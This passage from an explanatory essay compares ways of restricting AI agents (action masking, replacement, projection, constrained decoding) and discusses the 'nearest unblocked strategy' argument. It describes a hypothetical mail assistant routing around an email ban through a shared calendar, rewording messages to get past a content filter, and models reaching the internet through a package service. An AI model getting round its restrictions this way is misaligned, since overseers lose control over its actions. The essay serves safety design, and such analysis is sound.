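These agents eventually recovered. In the largest of the three network designs tested, they reached an average score of 43.9, compared with 45.6 for agents with a mask. But without the correct mask, the masked agents' score fell to −0.9, a far worse drop than in Huang and Ontañón's game. Zabounidis and colleagues largely fixed this by also training the network to predict which actions were valid. With those predictions in place of the correct mask, the agents scored 43.2.

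The results suggest a risk for structural prevention. An assistant trained without a send function has had no reason to learn when sending is wrong, and an update that adds the function could expose that gap. The comparison with games is limited, though, because an invalid move achieves nothing and an agent loses nothing by giving it up, while a forbidden message may achieve exactly what the assistant's training rewarded. A penalty then has to outweigh that reward.

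Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* recommends hiding an action from a language-model agent until the conditions for using it are met, much as Risk-Aware Causal Gating does. Salesforce calls this a "filter", even though it leaves the model no forbidden action to attempt. Salesforce does not provide measurements of how well it works.

### Whether the agent knows it was overruled

Krasowski and colleagues tested masking, replacement and projection on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms. All three methods kept the systems within their safety limits, while unrestricted agents broke the limits even after training had converged. On the drone task, agents using replacement earned the highest rewards on average.

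This doesn't show that masking is worse in general. Three of the five algorithms chose from a continuous range, such as any level of thrust, instead of a list of separate actions. No one had published a form of masking for continuous ranges, so the researchers devised a simple one for the test. They report that masking performs well when the agent chooses from a list.

With replacement and projection, designers must also decide what the agent should learn from an action that the safeguard changed. In the simplest approach, the agent credits the result to the action it requested rather than the one carried out. Krasowski and colleagues got better results by adding a penalty each time the safeguard stepped in. The penalty helped by showing the agent that it had been overruled. Agents then earned more reward, needed fewer corrections, and on average did better than unrestricted agents.

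Designers can instead have the agent learn from the action that took place. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends taking that action into account, but in Krasowski and colleagues' tests this helped only with projection. With replacement it made the results worse, perhaps because a replacement action can be very different from anything the agent would have chosen.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain why silent corrections can slow learning. Suppose that a safeguard limits a car to 50 km/h. Whether the agent selects 60 or 200, the car travels at 50 and the agent gets the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't show that 60 was nearly acceptable, a problem Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the square of the difference between the selected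 speed and the actual speed. The penalty is then 100 times some chosen weight for selecting 60 and 22,500 times that weight for selecting 200, which gives the agent an incentive to select speeds closer to the limit.

Markgraf and colleagues also compared placing the safeguard outside the agent with building it in. They proved that the best achievable result is the same for both designs, and that with some learning algorithms the agent learns identically at every step. With other algorithms, it learns differently under the two designs. Aliasing did more harm when the safeguard was built in, but after suitable corrections the built-in safeguard could match or beat the external one. The equivalence view therefore holds for the best possible agent, but not always for the agent that training produces.

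### Masking words instead of actions

A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. *Constrained decoding* masks some tokens at each step so that the finished text follows a fixed format, such as the grammar of a programming language. As *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes it, the software blocks a token if no continuation would satisfy the format. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that this guarantee covers what the model can output, not which outputs it rates as probable, and that a program in the correct format may still do the wrong thing.

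The alternative to masking is to let the model finish, reject the text if it breaks the format, and try again. For a single choice, the two methods give the same probabilities. If the mail assistant must choose again every time it picks "send", it waits with probability 0.4 and drafts with probability 0.6, as it does under a mask.

For a series of choices, the results can differ. Suppose that a model proposes a day for a meeting and then a time of day, and that the format allows only mornings:

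| Output | Model's own probability | Reject and retry | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday morning** | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 11% | 50% |
| **Monday evening** | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0% | 0% |
| **Tuesday morning** | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 89% | 50% |
| **Tuesday evening** | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0% | 0% |

The model assigns Tuesday morning eight times the probability of Monday morning, and retrying preserves that ratio. With masking, the model picks the day first, and the mask allows both days because either could still lead to a morning. If the model picks Monday, the mask then forces it to write "morning", which it would have written only one time in ten without the mask. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a more extreme example with 17 equally likely valid outputs, where masking raises the probability of one of them from 1/17 to 1/2.

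Retrying is accurate but can be slow. In the meeting example, 45% of outputs are valid, so the model needs about 2.2 attempts on average. If only one output in a thousand were valid, it would need about a thousand. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that for masking to produce the same probabilities, the software would have to weight each token by the chance that the model would go on to produce a valid text after it. In the meeting example, those chances are 0.1 after "Monday" and 0.8 after "Tuesday", so the weighting restores the ratio of one to eight.

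Calculating these chances exactly is generally impractical for real text, according to *GrammarRL* (2026), which instead trains the model by reward with the mask in place. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes one method for estimating the chances. Masking can also improve results without any correction. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), masking helped with writing code when the constraint suited the task, and it helped a small model more than a large one.

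Masking and retrying allow exactly the same outputs, so they are equivalent if only their possible traces are compared. But the mask makes Monday morning more than four times as likely. If that meeting clashed with another, the mask would have made a permitted mistake much more common. The rate of such mistakes measured without a mask may therefore change when a mask is added.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

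Masking doesn't change the agent's goal, so the agent may look for another way to achieve it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on advanced AI design, argues that a system denied its best option will tend to take the most similar remaining option. In its main example, programmers tell an AI to make people happy, then find that it plans to give them heroin. When they penalise heroin, it turns to cocaine, and when they penalise a whole list of drugs, it considers inventing a new one.

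The argument is about penalties and other attempts to exclude bad behaviour, and one can test whether it applies equally to missing actions. Suppose that the mail assistant's training rewards it for getting a report to a colleague quickly. It values emailing the report at 10, posting it in a shared calendar at 9 and asking the owner first at 6. The owner wants it to ask, but the developers think only of restricting email:

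| Restriction | Value of email | Value of calendar | Value of asking | The assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10 | 9 | 6 | Email |
| **Penalty of 0.5 for email** | 9.5 | 9 | 6 | Email |
| **Penalty of 5 for email** | 5 | 9 | 6 | Calendar |
| **Filter that refuses all email** | 0 | 9 | 6 | Calendar |
| **No send function** | Unavailable | 9 | 6 | Calendar |
| **No send function or calendar access** | Unavailable | Unavailable | 6 | Ask |

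Once the assistant has learned that the filter refuses all email, it makes the same choice as an assistant with no send function. The argument therefore counts against any incomplete prohibition, not just filters. For example, OpenAI's models had no direct internet connection but reached the internet through a package service.

The argument is even stronger against a filter that has to judge content. If version A's filter refuses a message, the closest alternative may be the same message in different words, and each refusal helps the assistant work out what the filter will accept. An assistant with no send function gains nothing by rewording. It has to find another route, and it usually has far fewer routes to try than it would have wordings.

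Projection replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. Krasowski and colleagues note that this moves every forbidden choice to the edge of the permitted range, so agents try actions at the edge disproportionately often. If the designers have set that edge slightly too far out, projection will keep selecting actions that should have been forbidden.

According to Arbital, the problem is likely only when a system searches for ways to reach a goal, has too many options for anyone to check, and has designers who can't state exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses, for example, designers who forbid the centre square can check that none of the other eight is a substitute. Sandbox designers can come closer to checking every option by giving a program only a few capabilities. Arbital therefore prefers an allowlist of strategies to a growing denylist.

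Arbital reports no experiments, and its evidence is an analogy with people who respond to a new law by doing the closest thing that is still legal. A critic in the comments agrees that adding one penalty after another would fail, but doubts that sensible developers would build an advanced AI that way. The critic may be right about how developers will set an AI's goals, but in computer security competent people do ban one route at a time, as Janus's developers did with their three successive rules for symbolic links.
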